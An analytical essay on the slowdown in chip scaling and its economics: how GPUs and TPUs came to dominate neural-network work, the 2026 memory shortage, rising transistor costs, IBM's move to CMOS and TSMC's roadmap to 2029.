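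People responded to slower progress by keeping their computers longer. In 2016 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that people now replaced their PCs every five or six years on average, instead of every four. If the number of PCs in use stays the same, this alone cuts yearly sales by 20 to 33%. The spread of smartphones and tablets probably contributed, but people also have less reason to buy a new PC that runs the same programs only a little faster.

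Lower sales are a serious problem for chipmakers because their fixed costs are high. According to Thompson and Spanuth, a new chip factory cost about $7 billion by 2018, and designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production cost about the same amount. They argue that the cycle in which sales pay for better chips can therefore also run backwards, with slower progress reducing sales and leaving less money for the next round of improvements.

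Masks, the patterned plates through which light prints circuits onto silicon, illustrate how fixed costs rose. Flamm reports that a set cost $450,000 to $700,000 for the 130 nm process in 2001, and $10 million to $18 million for the 14 nm process. If a manufacturer uses a 14 nm set for 5,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips, the masks cost $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer, and processing adds roughly $6,000 to $10,000. If the chip sells poorly and the manufacturer needs only 500 wafers, the masks cost $20,000 to $36,000 per wafer, several times as much as the processing.

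Intel could spread these costs over hundreds of millions of processors a year. Designers of chips that sold in smaller numbers often stayed on older processes, where each transistor cost more to make but the masks and design work were much cheaper. As a result, old factories that might once have closed stayed open, and in 2016 the industry expected capacity on the older 200 mm wafers to grow by almost 20% by 2020.

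The number of manufacturers making leading-edge chips fell from 25 at the beginning of the century to three. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, was one of the last to leave. It abandoned its 7 nm process in August 2018 because most of its customers had no plans to use it. That left Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC.

Thompson and Spanuth also projected that sometime between 2026 and 2032 the market would be able to support only one leading-edge manufacturer. All three companies entered 2026 with new processes in production, which TSMC and Samsung call 2 nm and Intel calls 18A. The projection could still come true, but it extended a trend from a period when PCs and phones paid for most new factories, and AI companies have since become very large customers. Governments have also intervened. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, so Intel's survival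 as a leading-edge manufacturer no longer shows that the market alone can support it.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI's demand for chips helps pay for new factories, but it has also made some chips scarce for other buyers. AI data centres need large amounts of memory from the same manufacturers that supply phones and PCs. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), citing the market research company IDC, reports that long-term supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, with further falls in 2027.

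Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Some of the rise in the average price must come from people buying more expensive models because the cheap ones have gone, so the price of a given phone has probably risen by less than 29%.

Slower scaling alone can't explain a price jump like this. If memory chips stopped improving, the cost of making them would level off, and phones would stop getting cheaper or better. A steep price rise within a year, while manufacturers are selling fewer devices, suggests that AI companies are outbidding them for a limited supply of chips. In Thompson and Spanuth's slow lane, by contrast, chips improve slowly but don't become more expensive.

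But the slowdown probably makes the shortage harder to end. Export prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 in South Korea, which makes most of the world's supply. Flamm's figures show that they then rose by about 2% a year over the next five years, long before AI companies bought memory on today's scale. When each new process doubled the bits on a wafer, a manufacturer could produce far more memory by upgrading an existing factory. With smaller gains in density, it needs more wafers to increase output by as much, and eventually more factories, which take years to build.

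Memory prices have gone back to falling quickly after past market disruptions. Their decline slowed to 25% a year in 1985–90 and 17% in 1990–95, then sped up to 46% a year in the second half of the 1990s. Flamm found that trade disputes had strongly affected prices during the slowdown. If AI orders level off or new factories open, memory could again get cheaper for phone and PC makers. But unless density starts to grow quickly again, prices are more likely to fall as they did in the 2010s than as they did in the 1990s.

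## Whether the stall caused the rise of AI accelerators

The AI companies that are outbidding phone makers for memory need much of it for accelerators, mainly GPUs. These chips took over AI work in the decade after clock speeds stalled. The stall made more people willing to switch, but AI would probably have moved to GPUs without it. Researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips before Intel gave up on faster clocks, and money from video games had paid for those chips. If the industry had turned to GPUs because of the stall, there would be more reason to expect a slowdown in transistors to bring another burst of invention.

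### Why a GPU suits neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of one connection, and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. If the computer handles 200 images at once, their numbers form one grid and the weights form another, and the layer's multiplications and additions become a single matrix multiplication. Training uses more multiplications of the same kind to work out how to change each weight.

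Drawing a video game frame is similar work, because the computer repeats a short calculation for each of a million or so pixels. GPU designers therefore give most of the chip to arithmetic circuits and much less to caches and control. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes a gaming card, the Nvidia GTX 280, that has 240 simple processors in 30 groups of eight. Each group shares 16 kilobytes of memory that is about ten times as fast as the card's main memory.

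An ordinary processor, or CPU, uses large caches and branch prediction to keep a calculation from waiting. A GPU instead keeps thousands of threads ready and switches to another set when one is waiting for data from memory. This keeps the arithmetic circuits busy only if there are thousands of independent calculations, which a large matrix multiplication provides. Memory also delivers data fastest when neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers, and programmers can easily arrange a matrix so that they do.

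Thompson and Spanuth compare two chips of 2016:

| | Intel Xeon E5-2690 v4 (CPU) | Nvidia P100 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB per second | 732 GB per second |
| Time to reach the nearest cache | 5–12 cycles | 80 cycles |

The first row overstates the GPU's advantage because it counts the CPU's threads but ignores its vector instructions. Each of the Intel chip's 14 cores can execute two vector instructions per cycle, each on eight 32-bit numbers, so the chip can do 224 multiplications per cycle. After adjusting for clock speed, the GPU does about seven times as much arithmetic as the CPU, not 50 times as much. That is close to its nearly tenfold advantage in memory bandwidth.

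The advantage of GPUs over CPUs also varies with the program and with who measures it. Nvidia's figures, which Thompson and Spanuth reproduce, range from 5-fold for a plasma simulation to more than 35-fold for a neural network. Researchers at Intel objected that such comparisons use poorly tuned CPU software, but they still found GPUs 2.5 times as fast when the software on both was well tuned.

A GPU's weak point is its slow link to the rest of the computer. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the card took about 20 milliseconds and spent most of that time moving data in and out. They avoided this delay by keeping the whole network on the card throughout training and loading training examples onto it in large batches. The network therefore had to fit in the card's one gigabyte of memory.

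### From video games to AlexNet

By 2005, GPU performance had been growing faster than Moore's law for several years. Geer's *Taking the graphics processor beyond graphics* (2005) attributes this to demand for more complex visual effects in games. Chipmakers had begun to let programmers create those effects by writing short programs for colouring pixels, and researchers soon used this feature for other purposes.

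Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, had to express their network's calculations as drawing operations. They stored the matrices of weights and inputs as textures, the images that a game wraps around 3D objects, and had the graphics card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. To colour each pixel, the card multiplied a row of one texture by a column of the other, so the finished image was the product of the two matrices.

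Oh and Jung's network detected text in photographs, and an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro gaming card ran it about 22 times as fast as a CPU did. Preparing the textures took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time, and the calculations alone ran more than 190 times as fast as on the CPU. They used the card only to run the network, not to train it.

Oh and Jung submitted their paper on 6 January 2004, four months before Intel cancelled Tejas. The paper does not mention any trouble with CPUs. They wanted to process images in real time, and a graphics card was much cheaper than custom hardware. Microsoft's patent application for machine learning on GPUs, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, goes back even further, to a first filing on 9 December 2003.

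In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), the same three inventors wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". A GPU avoided the cost problem because every PC already had one, and largely avoided obsolescence because gamers kept paying for better ones. Their network trained and ran just over three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

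Nearly every computer had a GPU, but the software for programming it was still poor, and few programmers were willing to describe their calculations as drawings. Buck moved to Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, released in 2007, which let programmers write GPU programs in a version of the ordinary language C. Games paid for the basic GPU, but making it useful for other work was a gamble by Nvidia, which built the extra circuits for CUDA into its gaming chips although most gamers had no use for them. In a 2023 speech at National Taiwan University, Jensen Huang recalled that the added cost had hurt the company's profits for many years.

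By 2009 the stall had become part of the case for training neural networks on GPUs. Raina and colleagues cited the power limit on clock speeds and the shift to adding CPU cores. Those cores were hard to use for training because a network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples and each adjustment depends on the one before, so the cores could not simply divide the examples among themselves. A GPU could instead split up the arithmetic within a single adjustment.

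Raina and colleagues wanted to train a network with 100 million weights, while the networks they found in then-recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. Training on their GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as training with well-tuned code on a CPU, with the biggest gains for the biggest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, training on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on a dual-core CPU.

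Convolutional networks, which move the same small filters across an image, took extra work to speed up. In 2006, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* showed how to turn their calculations into ordinary matrix multiplication. In 2010, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke used CUDA to train such networks about a hundred times as fast as on a CPU, in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*. They considered training on large sets of high-resolution images too demanding for ordinary CPUs.

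This kind of network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the winner, AlexNet, on two gaming GPUs in under a week. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 16.4% of the images, compared with 25.8% for the best program of 2011. Thompson and Spanuth report that every winner since had also been a deep neural network running on GPUs.

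### Twelve GPUs against 16,000 cores

A large company could also train big networks on CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained the cat-recognising network in Hooker's example on 1,000 of Google's machines for three days. The network had a billion weights. It learned from unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, but one of its units still came to respond strongly to human faces.

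In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment at Stanford with gaming GPUs and then trained a much larger network. Andrew Ng was on both teams.

| | Google | Stanford, repeat | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
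| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Accuracy of the best face detector | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

A program that always answered "no face" would score about 65% on these tests.

Hooker describes the repeat as using two CPU cores and four GPUs, which understates the hardware. It used three servers, each with four GPUs and two quad-core CPUs. The Register reported in 2013, citing *Wired*, that Google's equipment had cost about $1 million and Stanford's about $20,000. It gave the lower price for the 16-server system, but that system's 64 GPUs alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price of about $500 each. The $20,000 more plausibly refers to the three-server version.

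Even so, Google's cluster probably had about 15 times the arithmetic capacity of the 12-GPU system that matched it, so the comparison does not mean that one GPU had the computing power of more than a thousand CPU cores. By NHR PerfLab's method, a 2009 Intel server core has a peak speed of 11.7 billion operations a second. If Google's 16,000 cores were similar, together they could in theory do 187 trillion operations a second, compared with about 12 trillion for the 12 GPUs.

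Much of that capacity went to waste because the machines had to keep exchanging results. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, a 2012 paper describing Google's software, Dean, Corrado and colleagues reported that their largest network trained only about 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. Coates and colleagues had far fewer machines to coordinate and connected them with InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. They calculated that copying a gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image.

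They also changed the neural network to suit the GPU. Their first GPU program reached 300 billion operations a second. They then arranged the network's units in blocks whose units all took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 885 billion operations a second. The saving therefore came from the GPU, the connections between machines and the redesigned neural network.

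More computing power did not automatically give better results. The network with 11.2 billion weights recognised faces, bodies and cats less well than the one with 1.8 billion. Coates and colleagues thought new algorithms might be necessary, which fits Karpathy's recollection that the field was short of ideas in those years.

Enough CPUs could train a network faster than a GPU, for those who could afford them. Dean and colleagues ran many copies of a speech-recognition network with 42 million weights across a large CPU cluster, and reached the same accuracy as a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time. Their method also worked for networks that would not fit in a GPU's memory, which was then typically less than six gigabytes. Most university researchers had no such cluster, but they could buy a gaming GPU.

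### Google's decision to build the TPU

Running speech recognition for all users was a bigger problem than training it. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity to run the neural networks. It spent 15 months and, by outside estimates, tens of millions of dollars on the first TPU instead of buying more CPUs or GPUs. According to Thompson and Spanuth, Google said the performance gain equalled seven years of Moore's law and the savings on data centres justified the cost.

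Slower progress in CPUs may have made the decision easier. Before the stall, replacing old servers would have supplied much of the extra capacity. By 2013 ordinary programs gained far less from a new server, but the peak arithmetic speed of server CPUs was still rising quickly, and neural networks could use much of that gain. The sudden jump in Google's demand for neural network computation was therefore a bigger problem than slow CPU progress, and a special chip could do that computation far more cheaply.

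### When a specialised chip pays for itself

Thompson and Spanuth's model gives the strongest reason to think the stall mattered. In this model, a buyer can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is much faster at first, but its speed stays fixed while the general-purpose chips catch up and may overtake it.

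Let Ps be the speed of the specialised chip and Pu the initial speed of the general-purpose one. Over T years the specialised chip does Ps × T units of work. If general-purpose chips improve continuously at rate r, they do Pu × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The specialised chip wins if it does at least as much work, which means that

Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

Here r is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement. It is 0.392 for 48% a year (2000–04) and 0.077 for 8% a year (2008–13). Thompson and Spanuth take both rates from the official price index.

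T is the time over which the two choices cost the same. If a specialised chip costs five times as much as a general-purpose one, and buyers replace the latter every four years, T is 20 years. The price of a specialised chip includes its manufacturing cost, k, and a share of the fixed cost of design, F, which the maker spreads over N chips. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a general-purpose chip costs 2k, half for manufacturing and half for fixed costs. With m as the number of years between replacements, this gives

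T = m × (k + F/N)/(2k) = (m/2)(1 + F/(kN))

They set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and k at $50. If the specialised chip is 100 times as fast and its maker sells 83,000, then F/(kN) is 7.2 and T is 16.5 years. At 48% a year, rT is 6.45 and the right-hand side of the inequality is 98, so a 100-fold speedup is just enough.

If general-purpose chips improve by only 8% a year, 15,000 sales are enough (the exact break-even volume is about 14,600). At 15,000 sales, F/(kN) is 40, T is 82 years and rT is 6.3, which requires an 87-fold speedup. The required speedup depends only on rT, so when r falls to a fifth, T can be five times as long without changing the required speedup. Each buyer can therefore afford a much larger share of the design cost.

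| Speedup | Chips needed at 48% a year | T | Chips needed at 8% a year | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |

The number of chips needed drops a lot, but T is 82 years, much longer than anyone uses a chip. T is this long because of the price. With 15,000 buyers, each specialized chip costs $2,050, as much as about 20 general-purpose chips at $100 each. The model assumes that the buyer purchases the general-purpose chips one at a time, every four years, until the money runs out. It also assumes that CPUs keep improving at 8% a year for eight decades, which would make them about 550 times as fast.

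A company whose work splits well across chips would buy all 20 now, rather than one after another, and get 20 times the speed of one. The specialised chip is 100 times as fast as one, so it would still do five times as much for the same money from the first day. If the company replaces everything after four years, the specialised chip pays off once the maker sells about 3,000, regardless of how fast CPUs improve.

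The rate of CPU improvement still matters while engineers are designing the chip. If the design takes two years, a planned 100-fold lead shrinks to 46-fold when CPUs improve by 48% a year, and to 86-fold at 8%. Break-even sales are then about 6,600 chips at the faster rate and 3,500 at the slower one, so the slowdown roughly halves the number a maker must sell. In Thompson and Spanuth's version, it cuts the number by more than four-fifths. The simpler calculation also leaves out electricity and the cost of rewriting software, but it describes a data centre running neural networks better than a sequence of purchases lasting 82 years does.

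The 8% rate comes from an index that probably exaggerated the slowdown. Sawyer and So found an average price fall of 14% a year for 2009–13, which corresponds to an improvement of 16% a year. Using that rate raises the break-even volume for a 100-fold speedup from 15,000 to about 29,000. The $50 manufacturing cost is an average over all Intel's processors, most of which went into PCs. Server chips often sold for thousands of dollars, so Google could justify a custom chip at a much lower volume.

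GPUs hardly needed the stall to pass this test, because game players had already covered most of F. If a GPU costs the same as a CPU, T is four years, and the GPU has to be 2.4 times as fast as the CPU if CPUs improve by 48% a year, or 1.2 times as fast if they improve by 8%. The threefold speedup that Steinkraus and colleagues measured was enough in either case. At three times the price of a CPU, a GPU would have to be 23 times as fast if CPUs improve by 48% a year, which was within the range that Raina and colleagues measured for neural networks.

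Thompson and Spanuth think deep learning users would probably have moved to specialised chips even if CPUs had kept improving quickly. Their argument that the stall drove specialisation is mainly about other users, who gain smaller speedups from specialised chips or make up smaller markets.

### What the stall did change

Supercomputers offer some evidence that slow CPU improvement pushes people towards accelerators. Many early supercomputers had specialised processors, and their owners moved to general-purpose ones when those were improving fast. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest machines used accelerators. After that, the share of newly listed machines with accelerators grew by about three percentage points a year, and in 2018 accelerators contributed more of the new machines' performance than CPUs did. The timing fits both the stall and the arrival of CUDA, so it is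 impossible to tell from these figures how much either contributed.

The stall in CPU clock speeds was not enough to make a specialised chip succeed. IBM, Sony and Toshiba's Cell processor reached the market in the PlayStation 3 in 2006, after the stall had begun. The line ended three years later, partly because the chip was so hard to program. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel accelerators, had to cut back in 2008 because of low sales. Both had much the same opportunity as Nvidia, but Nvidia also had a huge market in games and, from 2007, software that ordinary programmers could use.

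The stall also made waiting for faster CPUs less attractive. CPUs improving by 52% a year would take six years to match a GPU that is 12 times as fast, and ten years to match one that is 72 times as fast. At the 23% a year of 2003–11, they would take 12 and 21 years. Before the stall, a cautious laboratory could reasonably have decided not to rewrite its programs for a card that CPUs would soon overtake. But even six years is longer than most research projects last, and GPUs would also have improved by then.

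### If CPUs had kept getting faster

If Dennard scaling had continued and CPUs had kept improving by 52% a year, by 2012 they would have run ordinary programs about seven times as fast as real CPUs did. Scherer and colleagues had already sped up their networks about a hundredfold by moving them to a GPU. A CPU seven times as fast would have closed only part of that gap, and training AlexNet on one might have taken months. A single run of that length would have been possible, but designing a network requires training and comparing many versions.

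GPUs use the same kind of transistors as CPUs, so continued Dennard scaling would have let them run at higher clock speeds too. Their advantage over CPUs in matrix multiplication comes mainly from how they use the chip's area, and faster transistors would not have removed it. Researchers would probably have moved neural networks to GPUs at about the same time, and the networks might have improved sooner.

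Other parts of the history could have been different if CPUs had kept improving quickly. Fewer scientists would have bothered to learn CUDA, and Nvidia's investors might have lost patience with it. Without usable GPUs, deep learning would have depended for longer on clusters like Google's, and a university team would have been less likely to produce the 2012 breakthrough. Methods that run badly on GPUs, such as those discussed in Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery", might also have had a better chance of being adopted.

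GPUs depended heavily on the growth in transistor counts that continued after 2004. The GTX 280 of 2008 had 240 arithmetic units, and the P100 of 2016 had 3,584 on a chip only slightly larger. The number of units doubled about every two years, the pace of Moore's law, with no increase in clock speed. Chipmakers could add units that fast only because transistors kept getting smaller.

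## Slowdowns in transistor density and cost

In 2004 chipmakers stopped getting faster clock speeds but kept getting more transistors for their money. Other slowdowns have affected things closer to what AI chips now depend on. Mainframe makers had to give up their fastest kind of transistor, many chip buyers stopped getting cheaper transistors, Intel was unable to move past one manufacturing process for years, and the memory cells on processors almost stopped shrinking.

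### How IBM replaced its fastest transistors

Mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines relied on, used bipolar transistors until the early 1990s. These were fast but drew current all the time, whereas CMOS circuits, the kind in nearly all chips today, draw most of their current when they switch. IBM began cooling its mainframes with water in 1964, and by 1987 companies that used liquid cooling earned 92% of mainframe revenue, according to Electronics Cooling's *Liquid Cooling Is Back* (2005). The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported in 1997 that a single bipolar processor consisted of hundreds of small chips in four water-cooled modules weighing tens of kilograms.

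In late 1992 Nick Donofrio, the new head of IBM's mainframe business, decided to drop bipolar chips. IBM's first large CMOS mainframes arrived in 1994. Each processor handled about 20 million instructions per second (MIPS), compared with about 60 for a bipolar one, so a job that needed a single fast processor would have taken about three times as long. IBM accepted the slower speed because the CMOS machines cost roughly a tenth as much to make.

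CMOS processors closed the gap with bipolar ones in three years. Helmut Schettler, who was responsible for CMOS chip design at IBM's Böblingen laboratory, told Computable that CMOS could double its speed every two years, while bipolar had taken five. At the CMOS rate, a 20 MIPS processor would reach 60 MIPS in 3.2 years. IBM's 1997 model reached 63 MIPS, Tech Monitor reported, and the company ended bipolar development that June, according to Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997). The next generation, which the IBM engineers Slegel and Averill (1999) helped design, more than doubled performance in 1998. Tech Monitor reported that its processor module used a fifth of the electricity of the bipolar one.

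IBM could move this fast because the replacement, CMOS, was already in mass production. IBM's Böblingen lab had been developing CMOS processors for small mainframes since the early 1980s, and by 1997 about two-thirds of all chips were CMOS. Makers of memory chips and PC processors were paying for most of the improvements to the technology.

Meanwhile, IBM sold software and hardware that let up to 32 mainframes, each with ten processors, work as one. Few customers had adopted it by 1997, and IBM found that customers were reluctant to split large jobs among many processors. Programmers were similarly reluctant a decade later. Hitachi kept improving its bipolar chips for such customers, reached 120 MIPS, and raised its share of the mainframe market from 7% to 22% in 1996. Hitachi's advantage lasted three or four years, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe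 CPUs to CMOS*. It then bought CMOS chips from IBM.

Owners of old bipolar mainframes bore much of the cost. In December 1994 the newsletter writer Hesh Wiener warned that the money users and leasing companies were putting into these machines was "going to evaporate". He advised users to consider selling their hardware and leasing back what they needed for about two years.

CMOS solved the heat problem for only about ten years. Electronics Cooling reported that by 2005 CMOS modules gave off as much heat for their size as the last water-cooled bipolar modules, and IBM resumed offering water cooling one day after the first Intel dual-core PCs went on sale.

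### What a transistor costs

The cost of a transistor is the cost per unit area of finished silicon multiplied by the area the transistor takes up. If a new process halves that area and the cost per unit area stays the same, each transistor costs half as much. Flamm shows that manufacturers long kept the cost per unit area nearly level by moving to larger wafers. The last such move, to 300 mm, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers to arrive with its 22 nm process, but they never did.

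Intel still reported large savings. By its figures, the cost of processing each square millimetre rose about 2.5-fold between its 130 nm and 14 nm processes, but the area per transistor shrank to 4% of its original size, so a transistor cost about a tenth as much. But around 2012 Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, complained that their transistors were getting cheaper more slowly, or not at all, as manufacturers moved from 28 nm to 20 nm. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that its 14 nm process had raised the cost per transistor.

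Both accounts could be right. Intel's figures cover manufacturing and probably leave out research and development. The charts that showed rising costs probably included masks and design. Designing an advanced system chip cost $270 million at 14 or 16 nm, up from less than $30 million at 90 nm. Flamm also doubts Intel's numbers, which show exactly the same 38% shrink at five processes in a row and so look more like a trend line than measurements.

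Nvidia and AMD responded by skipping 20 nm, so their graphics chips stayed at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016, as deep learning took off. Without cheaper transistors, they had to get more work out of each one. An ExtremeTech article archived at dotat.at connects Nvidia's complaint about costs with its redesign of its GPUs for performance per watt.

Estimates for later processes suggest that the cost stayed roughly flat and may now be rising:

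| Change of process | Wafer cost | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | +82% | about +78% | +2% |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | +35% | +56% | −13% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, at a rumoured price | at least +50% | at least +15% | about +30% |

The first row comes from a model in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, in which a large chip costs $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. The density figure is implied by those costs. The second row comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which called the improvement the weakest for a major process in more than 50 years. The last row is based on reports that TSMC would charge $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, put the 3 nm price below $20,000 and doubted that large customers would pay $30,000. The cost per transistor would rise if a 2 nm wafer cost more than about $23,000.

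Zvi Or-Bach argued in 2014 that the decline in cost stopped at 28 nm. He runs a company that promotes 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but Milind Shah, a Google engineer, told a 2023 conference much the same. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip will roughly double between TSMC's 5 nm process and A16, its next major one, from about $5.40 to about $11. He is more confident that the cost will rise than he is of the amount. One cause is the rising cost of factories. He estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm.

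The price that AI companies pay for transistors has not fallen much either. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to the research group Epoch AI. The 2016 chip had 15.3 billion transistors and the 2022 chip had 80 billion, so the price per billion went from about $370 to $425. These prices include memory and Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI also found that the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, even though its transistors were no cheaper.

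### Intel's delay at 10 nm

Intel introduced a new process about every two years through 14 nm in 2014. It then tried to make 10 nm 2.7 times as dense as 14 nm. Intel planned to have 10 nm ready by about 2016, but shipped only a few chips in 2018, produced laptop processors in quantity in 2019, and released its first 10 nm server chips in 2021. TSMC took smaller steps and had 7 nm in volume production in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020.

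The process names exaggerate Intel's lag, since its 10 nm was roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm (Hoover Institution, 2023). Even so, AMD was selling server processors made on TSMC's 7 nm process nearly two years before Intel had comparable ones. Intel lost its manufacturing lead and many customers, and its desktop processors stayed at 14 nm until 2021.

The delay hardly affected AI chip designers, because Nvidia's A100 and Google's fourth-generation TPU both used TSMC's 7 nm process. An equally long delay at TSMC would do far more damage today, because TSMC makes most leading AI chips and only two other companies manufacture at the leading edge.

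### The memory cells that stopped shrinking

Processor caches are made of SRAM, which normally uses six transistors to store each bit. An SRAM cell covered 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's 5 nm process. It was 5% smaller in the first version of the 3 nm process but returned to 0.021 in the cheaper version that most customers used, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. Logic circuits, which do the calculations, kept shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) concluded that SRAM scaling appeared to have "completely collapsed".

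SRAM scaling has recovered only slightly. TSMC still uses a 0.021 µm² cell at 2 nm, but fits about 10% more memory into the same area by devoting less of it to the circuits around the cells, as Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.

If SRAM doesn't shrink, a chip with a lot of cache can lose the cost benefit of a new process. For example, a 5 nm chip might be half logic and half SRAM by area. If the logic becomes 56% denser at 3 nm and the SRAM stays the same size, the new chip still takes up 82% of the original area, and 61% of the new chip is SRAM. With wafers costing 35% more, the chip costs about 11% more to make. A chip made entirely of logic would be 13% cheaper.

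Buyers of processors and GPUs paid some of the added cost, and designers avoided some of it by moving memory to cheaper silicon. In AMD's MI300 AI accelerator, 5 nm compute chips sit on top of 6 nm chips that hold the largest cache. Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, joined two chips of nearly the maximum printable size and used an improved version of the previous generation's manufacturing process. It had 2.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, mostly because it had about twice as much silicon.

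### The roadmap at the end of 2026

TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, has been in volume production since late 2025, and an improved version was due in the second half of 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. Intel and Samsung also have 2 nm-class processes in production. The table lists TSMC's claims for its own process. A customer can take the gain in speed or the saving in power, but not both in full.

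| Process | Production | Compared with | Speed | Power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 3 nm | +15% | −30% | over +15% |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P, the improved N2 | +3–4% | −8–10% | +2–3% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | about +20% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | some gain | some saving | about +6% |

The A13 and N2U figures come from TSMC (2026), and the N2 figures from a TSMC research paper. A16 supplies power through the back of the chip to leave more room for wiring on the front. It has been delayed to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TSMC plans not to use the newest and most precise printing machines, known as High-NA EUV, until at least 2030.

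The combined gains from 3 nm to A13 make chips about 1.5 times as dense in roughly six years. Doubling every two years would make them eight times as dense. The slowdown began earlier. Chen finds in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* that TSMC's density gains fell short of a doubling at both 5 nm and 3 nm.

Power is improving faster than density. A chip that uses 30% less power for the same work can do 43% more work with the same electricity, which matters a great deal to a data centre that cannot get a bigger supply. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Move To 2nm?* gives lower power as a main reason to keep shrinking transistors, and predicts that most of the circuitry in future systems will stay on older processes. But TSMC's power claims are hard to check. Jones found that a graph TSMC showed at a conference implied a 55% improvement in efficiency from 3 nm to 2 nm, while TSMC's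 text claimed a 30% power improvement. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but TSMC left the graph out of the final paper.

Manufacturers are also fitting more silicon into each package. The largest packages TSMC makes today have room for 5.5 times the area that its machines can print in one exposure. It plans to increase this to 14 times in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. Packages can therefore keep gaining transistors even when density barely improves. But each extra square millimetre costs about as much as the last and uses about as much power, so larger packages do little to reduce the cost of computing.

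Beyond A13, the leading candidate is to stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit vertically. Intel (2023) demonstrated stacked transistors with power delivered from the back. Imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers develop future processes together, has also worked on forksheet transistors, which put an insulating wall between the two types so they can sit closer together. According to Tom's Hardware, imec projected that forksheets could fit about 60 megabits of SRAM per square millimetre, nearly twice the density at 3 nm. Stacking could make circuits considerably denser without shrinking the transistors, but it adds manufacturing steps, so it may not reduce costs.

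Flash memory is an encouraging precedent for increasing density without shrinking components. When further shrinking stopped being worthwhile at around 16 nm, Micron and its rivals began stacking memory cells vertically, and flash chips now have more than 300 layers. Stacking works less well for processors. Manufacturers can form many flash layers in the same few steps, and most flash cells are idle at any moment, whereas layers of busy logic would heat one another.

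### Forecasts of the end

In 2016 Bill Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, said the company would need a new chip technology within four or five years. He named two candidates, tunnelling transistors and spintronics, which uses the magnetic properties of electrons. Ten years later, leading processors still use silicon CMOS.

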